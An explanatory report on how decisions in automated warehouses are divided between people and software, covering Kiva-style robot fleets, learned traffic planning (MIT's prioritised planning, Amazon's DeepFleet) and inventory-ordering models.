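# Who decides in an automated warehouse: people, learned software and fleets of robots

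## What is decided in an automated warehouse, and who can decide it

In an automated warehouse, machines do much of the moving, storing and sorting of goods. The software that directs them also directs many of the workers. In one widespread design, low robots drive under shelves, lift them and carry them to workers at fixed stations, who take out what customers have ordered. The design comes from Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company whose first permanent installation opened in 2006. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012.

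Amazon describes itself as the world's largest operator of mobile robots. It claimed one million robots across more than 300 facilities in an announcement covered in July 2025 (Ticong, 2025, *Amazon’s Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*). The fleet still exceeded a million in October 2026, alongside more than 1.5 million employees (Infobae, 2026, *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos*). Most of these robots only carry things. An Amazon vice-president said in an interview that the company has thousands of arms that can grasp an item or a package (relayed in Huxiu, 2026, *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*). All these figures are Amazon's own.

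Other firms run or build such warehouses. Symbotic, also from Massachusetts, supplies complete automated systems to retailers and wholesalers and had 59 in operation at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, according to CMC Markets' *SYM Stock*. Its partner Walmart is extending the technology from distribution centres to shops. *Walmart equipping a store with Symbotic fulfillment system* (Garland, 2026) reports on an early installation. Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses where robots travel on top of a grid of stacked crates, and sells the system to other supermarkets.

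Running any of these buildings requires constant operational decisions, such as choosing a route, setting an order quantity or moving staff. People or software must make each decision within days at most, and often within seconds. How to divide these decisions between people and software is disputed. The answer depends on whether people improve the software's decisions when they step in, whether anyone can supervise a large fleet, which failures hurt workers, and who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

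### One order through the building

Before a customer orders a book and a bottle of shampoo, a person or a program has already decided how many of each to hold. *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011), an account by two Kiva engineers, describes a typical warehouse as holding three days' worth of stock, so a third of it needs replacing every day. When a case of books arrives, a worker loads it into a bin on one of the movable shelves. The software picks the bin, which need not be where books were stored before. A product may occupy a hundred bins around the building if it sells fast, or only one or two if it sells slowly. The choice of bin also depends on the product's size and on what else is on the shelf. A shelf full of fast sellers can be kept near the stations, and if peanut butter is stored beside jelly, one trip may serve both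 lines of an order.

Each incoming order must be assigned to a station, where a worker typically fills four to twelve orders at once while hundreds more wait. It helps to choose an order that shares products with those the worker is already filling, because one shelf visit can then serve several orders. Engineers call the average number of units a worker takes from a shelf per visit "pile-on". It has a large effect on cost, because raising it from one to two roughly halves the number of robots a building needs. But an order may have to go first, whatever it contains, if its truck is leaving soon.

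This choice of station seems to matter more than most. In *Decision Rules for Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems*, Merschformann, Lamballais and colleagues (2018) simulated a warehouse and swapped the rules for one decision after another. The rule for assigning customer orders to stations had a strong effect on throughput (the number of items or packages a building processes in an hour), but the rules for choosing shelves and putting them back did not. This evidence is independent of Amazon, but it comes from a simulation.

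The next decision is which shelf to bring. A few shelves or several hundred may hold something the station needs, and Kiva's software weighed each one's distance against the number of useful items on it. The software then matches a robot to the shelf, ideally one that has just set another shelf down nearby, and times the robot's departure so that it does not have to queue at the station.

The robot also needs a route. Kiva used A*, a textbook search method. At each step, A* extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. This is enough for one robot on an empty grid, but with hundreds of others on the floor, the shortest route may lead into congestion, the delay robots cause one another by competing for the same space. At worst, the result is deadlock, where robots block one another and none can move without outside help. One-way aisles reduce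 both congestion and deadlock. Here, "coordination software" means the programs, learned or not, that assign tasks and routes to the whole fleet.

At the station a laser pointer marks the bin and the worker takes out the book. A staffing decision earlier in the shift put her there, and her speed is partly a decision too. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, reported that Kiva's system presented a new shelf face every six seconds, which sets a baseline of 600 order lines an hour, a rate Kiva had sustained in its own test facility. Pace is the rate at which a worker must complete tasks, whether a quota or the arrival of work sets it. Here the arrival of shelves sets it, even if no manager specifies a rate.

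In a few buildings, a robot arm may do the picking. Amazon's Vulcan, which has force sensors that give it something like touch, works on the compartments that people find hardest to reach. According to deployment figures in Huxiu, it extracted the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. But about 19.4% of requests went to people because the software could not plan the pick, which required extra shelf movements. Each such case is an exception, meaning an event that the software cannot resolve and passes to a person.

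The shelf must then be parked. Using the nearest free space saves time now, but using one near the shelf's next destination saves time later. *Deterministic Pod Repositioning Problem in Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (2018) gives an example with one shelf and four free spaces, each the best choice under a different assumption about where the shelf will go next. How often the shelf moves also matters. In Enright and Wurman's example, a fast shelf might move every 15 minutes and a slow one every two hours. Over two hours, a convenient space would therefore save time on eight trips if it held the fast shelf, but on only one if it held the slow shelf.

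Finally, the packed order may get stuck. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider tour of Amazon's building in Tracy, California, quotes a process assistant there as saying, "We call the shots." She watches the machines and sends colleagues to wherever equipment has stopped or a package has jammed.

People in the building also have floor knowledge, meaning facts that the software's data do not contain. During one Kiva installation, for example, an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the robots' floor to reach wiring in the rafters. Kiva's staff used a software tool to close off a large area, the robots drove around it, and the stations kept working.

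### How often each decision comes up

Some of these decisions are made far more often than others. The table gives a rough order of magnitude for each rate in a large building. The rate for assigning orders follows from an example in Wurman and colleagues of a bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes in sixteen working hours.

| Decision | What prompts it | Rough frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Which shelf, which robot, which route, where to park | A robot or a shelf comes free | Several times a second |
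| Which order goes to which station | A finished order leaves a station | About twice a second |
| Which truck's orders come first, where staff stand, whom to send to a jam | A deadline, a queue, a stoppage | Every few minutes to every few hours |
| How much of each product to hold and reorder | Sales and deliveries | Daily or less often |

Slower choices, such as the number of robots to buy or the layout of the floor, belong to planning and fall outside operational decisions.

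If people had to approve the choices in the top row, a warehouse could need more people to check the robots than to pick the goods. In Enright and Wurman's example, 1,000 robots each make a five-minute round trip, so about 3.3 (1,000 ÷ 300) come free every second. If a person needs ten seconds to check and approve a proposed match of robot and shelf, keeping up would take 33 people at all times. Every trip also involves choosing a shelf, a route and a parking space, and approving all four choices at the same speed would take about 133 people. Wurman and colleagues estimated about 200 robots for 25 pickers in their bookseller example, though the ratio varies with the products. At that ratio, a warehouse with 1,000 robots has about 125 pickers. Amazon's million robots average more than 3,000 per facility, though not all of them carry shelves.

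The main obstacle to having people check robots' decisions is the number of people needed, more than the delay. Four checks of ten seconds each would add 40 seconds to a 300-second trip, which is a large delay but a conceivable one. Ten seconds may be too long to wait, however, when a robot must change its route in traffic.

Matches and routes come up too often for a person to approve each one. People can still choose what the software should aim for, close part of the floor or deal with exceptions, because these decisions come up far less often. Frequency is also no reason to automate a staffing move, which a manager has minutes to decide, or a stock order, which she may have a day to decide. Anyone who wants software to make those decisions needs another argument, for instance that software makes them better.

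### Rules, optimisation and learned models

Warehouse software uses several techniques side by side. The simplest is a hand-written rule, such as "park the shelf in the nearest free space". Kiva's programmers wrote more refined rules of thumb, called heuristics, that scored each option by its cost to the warehouse owner. Wurman and colleagues gave several reasons for not trying to compute one best plan for the whole building. Orders arrive all day and truck schedules shift, which leaves no quiet period for a long calculation. The problem may include tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of bins. The best plan also depends on future traffic and people's varying response times, so a finely tuned plan would soon stop working.

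Optimisation works well on smaller parts of the problem, such as matching robots to shelves. A program searches the possible combinations for the one that scores best on an objective that people have written down. Suppose robot A is 10 seconds from shelf 1 and 12 from shelf 2, while robot B is 14 seconds from shelf 1 and 40 from shelf 2. A rule that serves shelf 1 first and sends the nearest robot assigns A to shelf 1 and leaves B to shelf 2, for a total of 50 seconds of empty driving. An optimiser compares the totals and sends A to shelf 2 and B to shelf 1, which takes 26 seconds. Gains in practice can be about this large. Merschformann and colleagues cite a study in which optimised order processing needed only half as many robots as simple rules did.

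A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Amazon uses one to choose which package its Robin arm should lift first from a jumbled pile. The company trained the model on records of real grasps to predict how likely each possible grasp was to succeed, instead of using a simple rule such as taking the highest package or the largest, which offers the most surface for suction. Huxiu reports that the learned strategy succeeded 93.73% of the time and the conventional one 92.28%, which means about a fifth fewer failed grasps. Amazon has taken the same approach to robot traffic with DeepFleet, a set of models that, according to *DeepFleet* (2025), learned from the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots.

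These techniques can also be combined. A learned model can estimate how long each route will take, an optimiser can use those estimates to assign robots, and a fixed rule can keep every aisle one-way. The mixture affects what a person can usefully object to. A manager can read a rule and say it is wrong for her building, and she can question an optimiser's objective. A learned estimate is much harder for her to challenge, because it is based on training data she has probably never seen.

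### Four ways to divide a decision

Suppose packages are piling up in the sorting area, and someone must decide whether to move five people there from packing. The company can divide that decision between people and software in four ways. First, the manager can decide for herself, using queue lengths and a forecast that the software shows on a screen. Second, the software can make a recommendation, a proposed decision that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Amazon announced a pilot of such an assistant, Project Eluna, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Third, the software can change the five assignments at two o'clock unless the manager makes an override, replacing the software's decision with another. Fourth, the company can choose enforcement, in which the software's decision takes effect and the system blocks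 or restricts overrides, for instance by requiring a director's consent.

When software recommends moving five people out of packing, they stay there unless the manager approves the move. If the software can make the decision, subject to her override, they move even if she is too busy to respond.

This list simplifies a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes types of automation by function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The four divisions above differ mainly in who selects the action. A program may gather and analyse all the information and still leave the choice to the manager. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its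 effects on the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Later researchers have doubted how well such models predict behaviour, so the scheme is safer to use for describing designs than for predicting their effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, for example, agreed with a colleague's suggestion that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do.

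It also leaves out whether people can use their authority in practice. A company's handbook might allow a shift manager to override the staffing software at her discretion, while the company counts her overrides, lists them in her appraisal and asks her to explain each one that preceded a late truck. If she follows the software and the truck leaves late, nobody asks her anything. She will probably soon stop overriding, even on an afternoon when she knows that half the people in packing started that week. She still has formal authority, but almost no discretion, meaning the authority in practice to depart from what the software says, and the building runs much as it would under enforcement.

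A shortage of time can have the same effect, even without a penalty. Amazon, in describing Eluna, says that operations managers watch dozens of dashboards while they respond to breakdowns and reallocate resources. A manager in that position may have the right to reject a staffing plan but no time to find out whether she should.

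## How learned models direct a fleet of robots

People cannot approve every route in a large warehouse, so how well the robots move depends on the coordination software. Two companies have published detailed accounts of learned models for this job. Symbotic funded a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a model decides which robots get right of way. That model has run only in simulation. Amazon built DeepFleet, which forecasts how robots will move. Amazon's published tests cover these forecasts, but the company also says DeepFleet has made real robots more efficient.

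### The routing problem

Engineers treat the warehouse floor as a graph, a set of locations joined by permitted moves. On a square grid, each location has up to four neighbours, and robots cannot enter cells with obstacles. Time advances in equal steps, and in each step a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. The MIT study, *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses the two standard rules for keeping robots apart. Two robots may not be in the same cell at the same time, and two neighbouring robots may not swap cells, because they would have to drive through each other. Finding paths for a whole fleet under these rules is called multi-agent path finding.

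In the textbook version of the path-planning problem, each robot has one goal, and the problem ends when every robot has arrived. In a warehouse, a robot that finishes one trip gets another, so the problem never ends. Researchers call this the "lifelong" version and judge a method by its throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches in a fixed time. This version is harder because paths that are quick now can leave robots in one another's way a minute later.

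A large fleet has too many possible joint plans to search for the best one. In each step, one robot has at most five choices (four moves and a wait), so two robots have up to 25 combinations and 100 robots have up to about 10^70. Practical methods therefore compute a good plan, not necessarily the best, in about a second.

### Planning one robot at a time

Prioritised planning, which dates from 1987, avoids the joint search by ranking the robots and planning their paths one at a time. The first robot gets its quickest path, as if the floor were empty. Each later robot gets the quickest path that doesn't conflict with those already planned. The computing work grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, so the method suits large fleets. But the software doesn't change earlier paths, so a robot near the bottom of the ranking may have a long detour or no path at all, even when another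 ranking would have worked for all of them.

An example with two robots shows how much the ranking matters. An aisle is one robot wide and five cells long, plus a junction cell at each end. Robots can step aside to the north or south of either junction, and every move takes one second. Robot B is in the aisle's second cell from the west, and its goal is the cell south of the western junction, three seconds away. Robot A is north of the western junction and has to reach the cell north of the eastern one, which takes eight seconds if no other robot is in the way.

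If B plans first, it drives straight out, and A waits two seconds for B to clear the junction. If A plans first, it drives straight in and blocks B, which has to back out of the eastern end, move aside, let A pass and then drive the whole aisle again.

| Who plans first | A arrives after | B arrives after | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 seconds | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| A | 8 seconds | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |

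Both plans avoid collisions, but the second causes six times as much delay. A common rule of thumb ranks robots by path length, longest first, on the theory that waiting matters less for a robot with a short trip. Here that rule would put A first and produce the worse plan.

Because new goals keep arriving, the software has to rank and plan repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues planned 20 steps ahead, let the robots carry out the first five, and then ranked and planned again from the robots' new positions. Each ranking therefore affects the next, because it determines where the robots will be.

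### Learning who goes first

A fleet of 100 robots has about 10^158 possible rankings. The simplest way to choose a ranking is to draw a few at random, plan with each and keep the best. This works surprisingly well, and Zheng and colleagues used it as their main baseline. Their method replaces the random draw with a neural network, a learned model made of layers of simple calculations.

The network's input is each robot's shortest path from its current position to its upcoming goals, calculated as if the other robots weren't there. It uses these paths to estimate where robots are likely to get in each other's way. It then ranks the robots by picking one for first place, another for second, and so on until every robot has a place. The picks are partly random, so the network can produce several different rankings of the same fleet. The classical planner computes paths for each ranking, and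 the software keeps the ranking with the best score. The score includes a heavy penalty for each robot left without a workable path.

The network never steers the robots. If the chosen ranking leaves some robots without a path, a repair step checks all the robots' intended moves and adds waits wherever two would collide. So a poor ranking can delay the robots, but it cannot cause a crash within the simulation.

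Zheng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to earn more. The reward after each round of planning was

R = −(1/N) × Σ (d + 1000c + 1000s)

where N is the number of robots and the sum runs over all of them. For each robot, d is the average distance to its outstanding goals. The value of c is 1 if the robot's next five planned actions are all waits and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if the planner found no path for it and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 robots are on average 30 cells from their goals, five of them are stuck and two have no path. The reward is −(30 + 50 + 20) = −100. Freeing the five stuck robots would raise it to −50, far more than the fleet could gain by driving a few cells closer to its goals. The weights of 1,000 therefore push the network towards preventing jams.

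Training also counted later rewards. A version trained to count only the next round learned faster but ended with lower throughput. Training for 120 robots, the largest fleet the researchers trained on, took about four days on one graphics processor.

### How a jam spreads and how robots get out of it

Suppose a robot stops at the entrance to a narrow aisle because another robot is coming out. A third robot stops behind the first, then a fourth, until the queue reaches the lane that connects the aisles. Robots heading for other aisles then have to stop too, and their queues block other junctions. If the queue also fills the space the outgoing robot needs, the congestion becomes a deadlock, because the first robot cannot enter until the outgoing one leaves, and the outgoing one cannot leave until the queue moves.

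Deadlock can also form without a queue. Four robots around a square may each need to move into the next one's cell. They could all move at once without breaking either rule, but software that checks them one at a time may find every target cell occupied and make all four wait. The repair step in the MIT study has this weakness. It guarantees that robots do not collide, but not that they make progress. Zheng and colleagues report that such loops were uncommon in their runs, but the repair step was still needed often in a crowded layout modelled on Symbotic's warehouses. With 120 robots, 97% of planning rounds began with at least one robot that had no workable path under the learned ranking, compared with 99% under random rankings. With 80 robots the difference was much larger, at 34% against 83%.

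In one simulated run with 100 robots, random rankings did about as well as learned ones at first. Then congestion built up and the number of finished trips fell. The researchers repeated the run with random rankings for the first 30 rounds, then switched to the network. The number of finished trips began to recover about 15 rounds later, and by round 100 the floor was far less crowded than under random rankings alone.

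The network had ranked the robots deep inside the jam above those at its edge. Some robots at the edge then backed away from their goals, opened the aisle and resumed their trips once the others were out. The better plan in the two-robot example also lets the robot inside the aisle go first. Nobody had programmed the network to make robots give way like this. This case study covers only one run, so it does not establish how often the network can clear a jam.

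Companies have good reason to want software that can keep robot traffic moving. According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, congestion or a collision may force a company to shut the building for hours while people fix the problem.

### How large the gain is

In simulation, average throughput was 25% higher than with the same planner using randomly drawn rankings. The gain depends heavily on crowding, ranging from about 3% with 80 robots on a layout modelled on an Amazon building to 80% with 120 robots on the Symbotic layout.

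Random ranking is also a weak baseline in some of these tests. The table gives the average number of goals each robot reached in 800 steps. The random and learned methods each tried five rankings per round, while the longest-first rule produced only one. The last column gives the best result among four established planning methods that use no learning, and the best method differs from row to row.

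| Layout | Robots | Random ranking | Longest path first | Learned ranking | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| Amazon | 100 | 25.9 | 20.9 | 28.8 | 26.6 |
| Amazon | 120 | 21.7 | 17.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Symbotic | 80 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Symbotic | 100 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| Symbotic | 120 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 10.1 |

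On the Symbotic layout, the longest-first rule alone produces roughly half of the improvement over random ranking, and in one case about two thirds. With 80 robots on this layout, an established search method beats the learned ranking by about 13%. The search method's performance then drops sharply as the number of robots grows, to 1.8 goals per robot with 120 robots, because it cannot finish its search in the one second allowed.

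A warehouse operator would care most about a different comparison, in which each method runs with the number of robots and the planning window that suit it best. In that comparison, the learned ranking beats the runner-up by 6% on the Amazon layout (3,364 goals against 3,170) and by 4% on the Symbotic one (1,740 against 1,666). Zheng told MIT News that even a 2 or 3% increase would matter greatly in a giant warehouse. But a company that already runs a well-tuned system should expect a gain much closer to 5% than to 25%. MIT News describes the 25% as a gain over traditional algorithms as well as random search, but in the study it is the average gain over random rankings.

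No live trial appears to have followed. In March 2026 MIT News called the system "still far away from real-world deployment". In *The Bottleneck for Dense Storage Isn’t Robot Performance. It’s the Traffic*, Symbotic's chief technology officer, Kuffner, presents the 25% as a simulation result and does not claim that the company's robots use the method. He says the company's production system runs more than 1,500 robots at a large site, with well over 100 on each level, and makes new plans roughly every five seconds. The simulated fleets of 80 to 120 robots were therefore not far from the number on one level.

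However, Symbotic's production system already ranks robots sensibly, by urgency. Each case has a deadline, such as a truck's departure, and robots carrying urgent cases plan first. The simulated trips had no deadlines, so the study cannot show whether the learned ranking would beat Symbotic's own when deadlines matter. A ranking that maximises finished trips might delay the last case for a late truck to let five other cases through.

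### DeepFleet forecasts traffic

Amazon started with a different problem, predicting what the robots on a floor will do next. Amazon wrote the software that controls them, but Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than they move would take too much computing power, because the fleet's planning already uses all the time available. A learned model can produce a forecast with much less computation. Amazon also hopes that a model trained to predict traffic will learn general knowledge that engineers can adapt to other tasks, much as chatbots grew out of models trained to predict the next word.

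The training data in *DeepFleet* are records of real robots, including each one's position, heading, goal and whether it is carrying something. Amazon's engineers built four models that differ mainly in how much of the floor they take into account and in what form:

- The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action from its own recent history and its surroundings, namely the 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest floor locations and 100 nearest objects. It does this for every robot in parallel.
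- The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's action, but it draws on the state of the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each cell is a pixel, and predicts the next picture as video software might.
- The graph-floor model keeps the floor as a graph, passes information between neighbouring locations and adds a mechanism for effects at longer range.

The engineers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had left out of the training. Each model forecast 60 seconds of movement one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, so errors can build up over the minute.

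One of the two measures compares each robot's predicted and actual movements, after stretching or compressing time to line them up as well as possible. A robot forecast on the right path but a few seconds late thus gets only a small position error. The other measure concerns congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

congestion delay = (actual time − free-flow time) ÷ actual time

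Free-flow time is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. If a set of trips takes 100 seconds and would have taken 80 in free flow, the congestion delay is 20% of the actual time. In the one-lane aisle, the delay is 15% when B plans first (2 ÷ 13) and 52% when A does (12 ÷ 23).

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Timing error | Error in congestion delay |
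|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 m | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.11 m | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 m | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 m | 21.35 | 14.22% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and timing is when robots load and unload. The last column gives relative error, so if the true congestion delay is 20%, an error of 3.4% puts the forecast between about 19.3% and 20.7%. The image-floor model's error would put that forecast at 57%. The robot positions it predicted also jumped widely from one second to the next.

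The robot-centric model did best on most measures, and the graph-floor model came fairly close on position with about a seventh as many parameters. Amazon's engineers conclude that robots mostly affect their neighbours, so giving every robot a view of the whole floor is wasteful. This is plausible, but the models also differed in size and in how much data they trained on, so the test does not isolate the cause. The engineers say the size differences make direct comparison difficult.

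The 3.4% error is in the total amount of delay. The same model's predicted paths are on average almost nine metres from the real ones, so a forecast could get the total right and still place the jam in the wrong aisle. That would be of little help to software trying to route robots around it. The published results also compare the four models only with one another. Without a comparison to a simpler forecast, such as assuming that the next minute will be as congested as the last, it is hard to judge how much the learning adds.

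### From forecasts to real robots

Amazon's mid-2025 announcement of DeepFleet claimed more than the technical paper did. *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (Francis, 2025) reported that the company expected DeepFleet to improve the robots' travel efficiency by 10% across its fulfilment network. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) described Amazon as already using the model to coordinate its fleet and called the 10% an estimate. The technical paper contains no test in which DeepFleet directs a robot, and it describes uses such as adaptive routing as future work.

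Amazon Science's later post claims that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, making the company's robot deployments 10% more efficient. But it ends by describing congestion forecasting as the models' first use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. These statements could both be true if the forecasts already feed into the older planning software. The post does not explain how Amazon measured the 10%, in how many buildings, or against what baseline. It also doesn't define "efficiency". If the term means trips per robot-hour, a 10% gain means the average trip takes about 9% less time, but it could equally refer to distance driven. No published test supports the claim. Amazon could run one fairly easily by switching DeepFleet on and off across comparable floors or days and publishing the throughput.

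Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes an earlier project that used delay forecasts to plan routes. The planner chose each robot's path without considering the other robots. Researchers trained a model to predict the delay at every location over the next minute, in ten-second windows, and gave these predictions to the planner. Suppose one route takes 40 seconds without congestion and another takes 48. The planner would normally choose the first. If the model predicts 15 seconds of delay on the first route and two on the second, the totals become 55 and 50, and the planner should choose the second. In simulations of sortation centres, which sort packages by destination, the predictions raised throughput by 4.4%. They also cut the error in estimated travel times by 30 to 40% compared with Amazon's production methods at the time.

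The 4.4% is modest, and close to the MIT model's lead over its best-tuned rivals. The two results come from different simulators and baselines, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, neither project offers evidence that better traffic software alone greatly improves a warehouse that already has decent planning.

### What a model inherits from past traffic

Amazon trained the robot-centric model by behaviour cloning, which means training it to give a high probability to whatever the real robot did next. If the old software sent robots through a crowded junction every afternoon, the model learns to predict, correctly, that they will go there. But if Amazon used the model's most likely action as a command, the robots would keep crowding the junction.

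The data used to train such a model reflect the old software's routes, the layouts, fleet sizes and product mix of the buildings they came from, and the times when staff closed an area or took robots out of service. Rare events, such as a severe deadlock, will be rare in the data too, so forecasts may be least reliable when a manager most needs them. The variety of floors in Amazon's data should reduce the problem. The seven floors in the test were new to the models, but their robots presumably ran on Amazon's existing software.

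Acting on a forecast can also move a jam instead of preventing it. If the model predicts a jam in aisle 4 and the planner sends every robot through aisle 5, the jam forms in aisle 5. The forecast for aisle 4 would have been right if the robots had kept to their old routes. Engineers can limit this problem by forecasting again every few seconds, by diverting only some of the robots, or by retraining the model on the new traffic. A test on recorded traffic cannot show how serious the problem is, because the recorded routes do not change in response to a forecast.

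A model trained by reinforcement learning inherits less from past traffic. The MIT network had no past traffic to copy and learned through trial and error to rank trapped robots first. However, it depends on its simulator, in which the robots all moved in step and were never late, and the layout had the general shape of a Symbotic warehouse but not its exact dimensions. Real robots accelerate, turn and sometimes stall. Zheng and colleagues say future versions should handle random delays and incomplete information, among other things. Amazon's engineers mention reinforcement learning as one way to adapt a pretrained model, so Amazon could combine the two approaches, but the published evaluation covers only prediction.

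### What people still choose

Software makes the individual routing decisions in all these systems, but people decide what counts as good traffic. In the MIT study, researchers chose to penalise a stuck robot by 1,000 points and found that leaving out the penalty lowered throughput. At Symbotic, shipping deadlines help set the ranking. These choices affect every route, and engineers at the supplier make most of them. A shift manager can tell the software that a truck is leaving early but is unlikely to know that the penalty exists.

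Some of this choice may move into the software. Amazon is piloting a new version of Proteus, a robot that moves heavy carts, in its laboratories and plans to use it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Workers can direct the new version in ordinary language. In Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, an Amazon vice-president says that a worker describes the task and the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing". Leaving the route to software takes little from the worker, but leaving the priority to it also lets it decide whose work waits.

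People also decide how many robots to put on the floor, and a manager who adds robots to clear a backlog could make it worse. In the MIT simulations of the Symbotic layout, with a 20-step planning window, going from 100 to 120 robots cut the fleet's total output by about 12%, even with the learned ranking. With a single random ranking per round, going from 80 to 120 cut it by 44%. On the more open Amazon layout, adding 50% more robots under the learned ranking increased finished trips by about 21%.

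People also choose the floor layout, which limits where a learned model will work. Zheng and colleagues trained a network on one Symbotic layout and tested it, without retraining, on four variants that had shorter or longer aisles or rearranged inbound and outbound docks. It beat random ranking on all four. But the network identifies each location by its position on a map of fixed size, so an operator who extends the building would have to retrain it.

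Finally, people can close part of the floor. Amazon quotes a worker who describes fetching an item that has fallen from a shelf. He uses his vest to activate an access path and walks out among the robots, and any that come too close to him stop. A closure removes locations from the planner's graph, and the next round of planning can route robots around them. If closures were rare in a forecasting model's training data, its predictions may be poor until the floor reopens.

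## How models set stock levels and orders

Robots can fetch only what the company has already bought and sent to their building. A large online retailer sells millions of products, and a person or a program must decide how much of each to buy and where to keep it. The reason to automate these decisions is their number, not a need for speed. Amazon and Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, both report that software now makes them on a large scale. People influence the decisions mainly through the costs, targets and limits they give the software.

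### From forecast to shelf

Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system* describes a chain of decisions that starts with models forecasting demand for every product. Buying systems then work out how much to order from each supplier, and placement systems divide the stock among hundreds of buildings. Once a case reaches a building, the warehouse software picks a bin for it.

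An error in the forecast affects every later step, including staffing. According to an Amazon job advertisement copied on abilityLinks, the company uses its forecasts to order stock automatically, decide where to place it and plan labour for hundreds of warehouses. A forecast that is too low could leave a building short of both shampoo and people to unpack the extra deliveries.

Amazon's older forecasting systems relied on sales history. Its newer model also uses weather patterns and holiday schedules, which Amazon says help it predict regional differences, such as summer sunscreen sales on Cape Cod. Retail Dive reported in 2025 that Amazon was using the model in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. Amazon says the model contributed to a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events. A company with a good forecast still has to decide how much to order.

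### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a forecast puts average demand for a shampoo at 100 bottles before the next delivery. If the company stocks exactly 100, it will run out about half the time. Whether it should stock more depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The textbook answer is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one:

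chance that stock covers demand = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

The shortage cost is the loss on each unit that a customer wants and cannot get, and the surplus cost is the loss on each unit left over. If these are 3 and 1, the company should hold enough stock to cover demand with a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. This is because one more unit saves 3 if a customer wants it and wastes 1 if nobody does, so it is worth adding as long as the chance that somebody wants it is above 25%.

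To turn 75% into a number of bottles, the company needs to know how widely demand varies. If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it falls between 80 and 120 about two thirds of the time. It stays below 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113 bottles, 75% of the time. This level is called the 75% quantile. The company orders enough to bring its stock up to that level, so if 40 bottles are already in stock or on their way, it orders 73. Shortages and surpluses then cost about 25 on average, compared with about 32 if the company stocks 100.

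Suppose the manufacturer tells a planner about an advertising campaign that isn't in the software's data. The campaign will raise average demand to 150 and leave the spread unchanged. The right level is now 163, where the average cost is still about 25. But the software orders up to 113, which leaves the company about 37 bottles short on average, at a cost of about 112. The planner's information is therefore worth about 87 on this order, provided she can act on it.

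If she raises the level to 163 and the manufacturer cancels the campaign, about 63 bottles are left over, and the cost is 63 instead of 25. Between levels of 113 and 163, the higher one has the lower expected cost when the chance that the campaign goes ahead is above about 30%. The threshold is below one half because a missing bottle costs three times as much as a spare one.

If the campaign were entered in the data, the model could correct the order without an override. Amazon's newer forecasting model uses planned promotions as an input, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon revamps supply chain, last mile delivery, warehouses with AI models*. Someone must still enter each promotion, and a brand's own campaign may never reach the retailer's database.

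### Learning to order by replaying the past

The newsvendor rule covers a single period, but a retailer orders the same product again and again. Deliveries arrive late, competitors change their prices, and customers who find a product out of stock usually buy it elsewhere. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network at Amazon to choose orders under these conditions. They used reinforcement learning, as the MIT traffic study did. What the network learns is a policy, meaning a rule that turns any situation into an order. Three elements define the task:

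- The state is the information available when an order is due. It includes stock on hand and on order, past demand, visits to the product's web page, the time to the next holiday, and the product's price, cost, brand and description.
- The action is the number of units to order. The program scales it by recent demand, so one network can handle both fast and slow sellers.
- The reward is the week's cash flow, which is the revenue from units sold minus the cost of units ordered.

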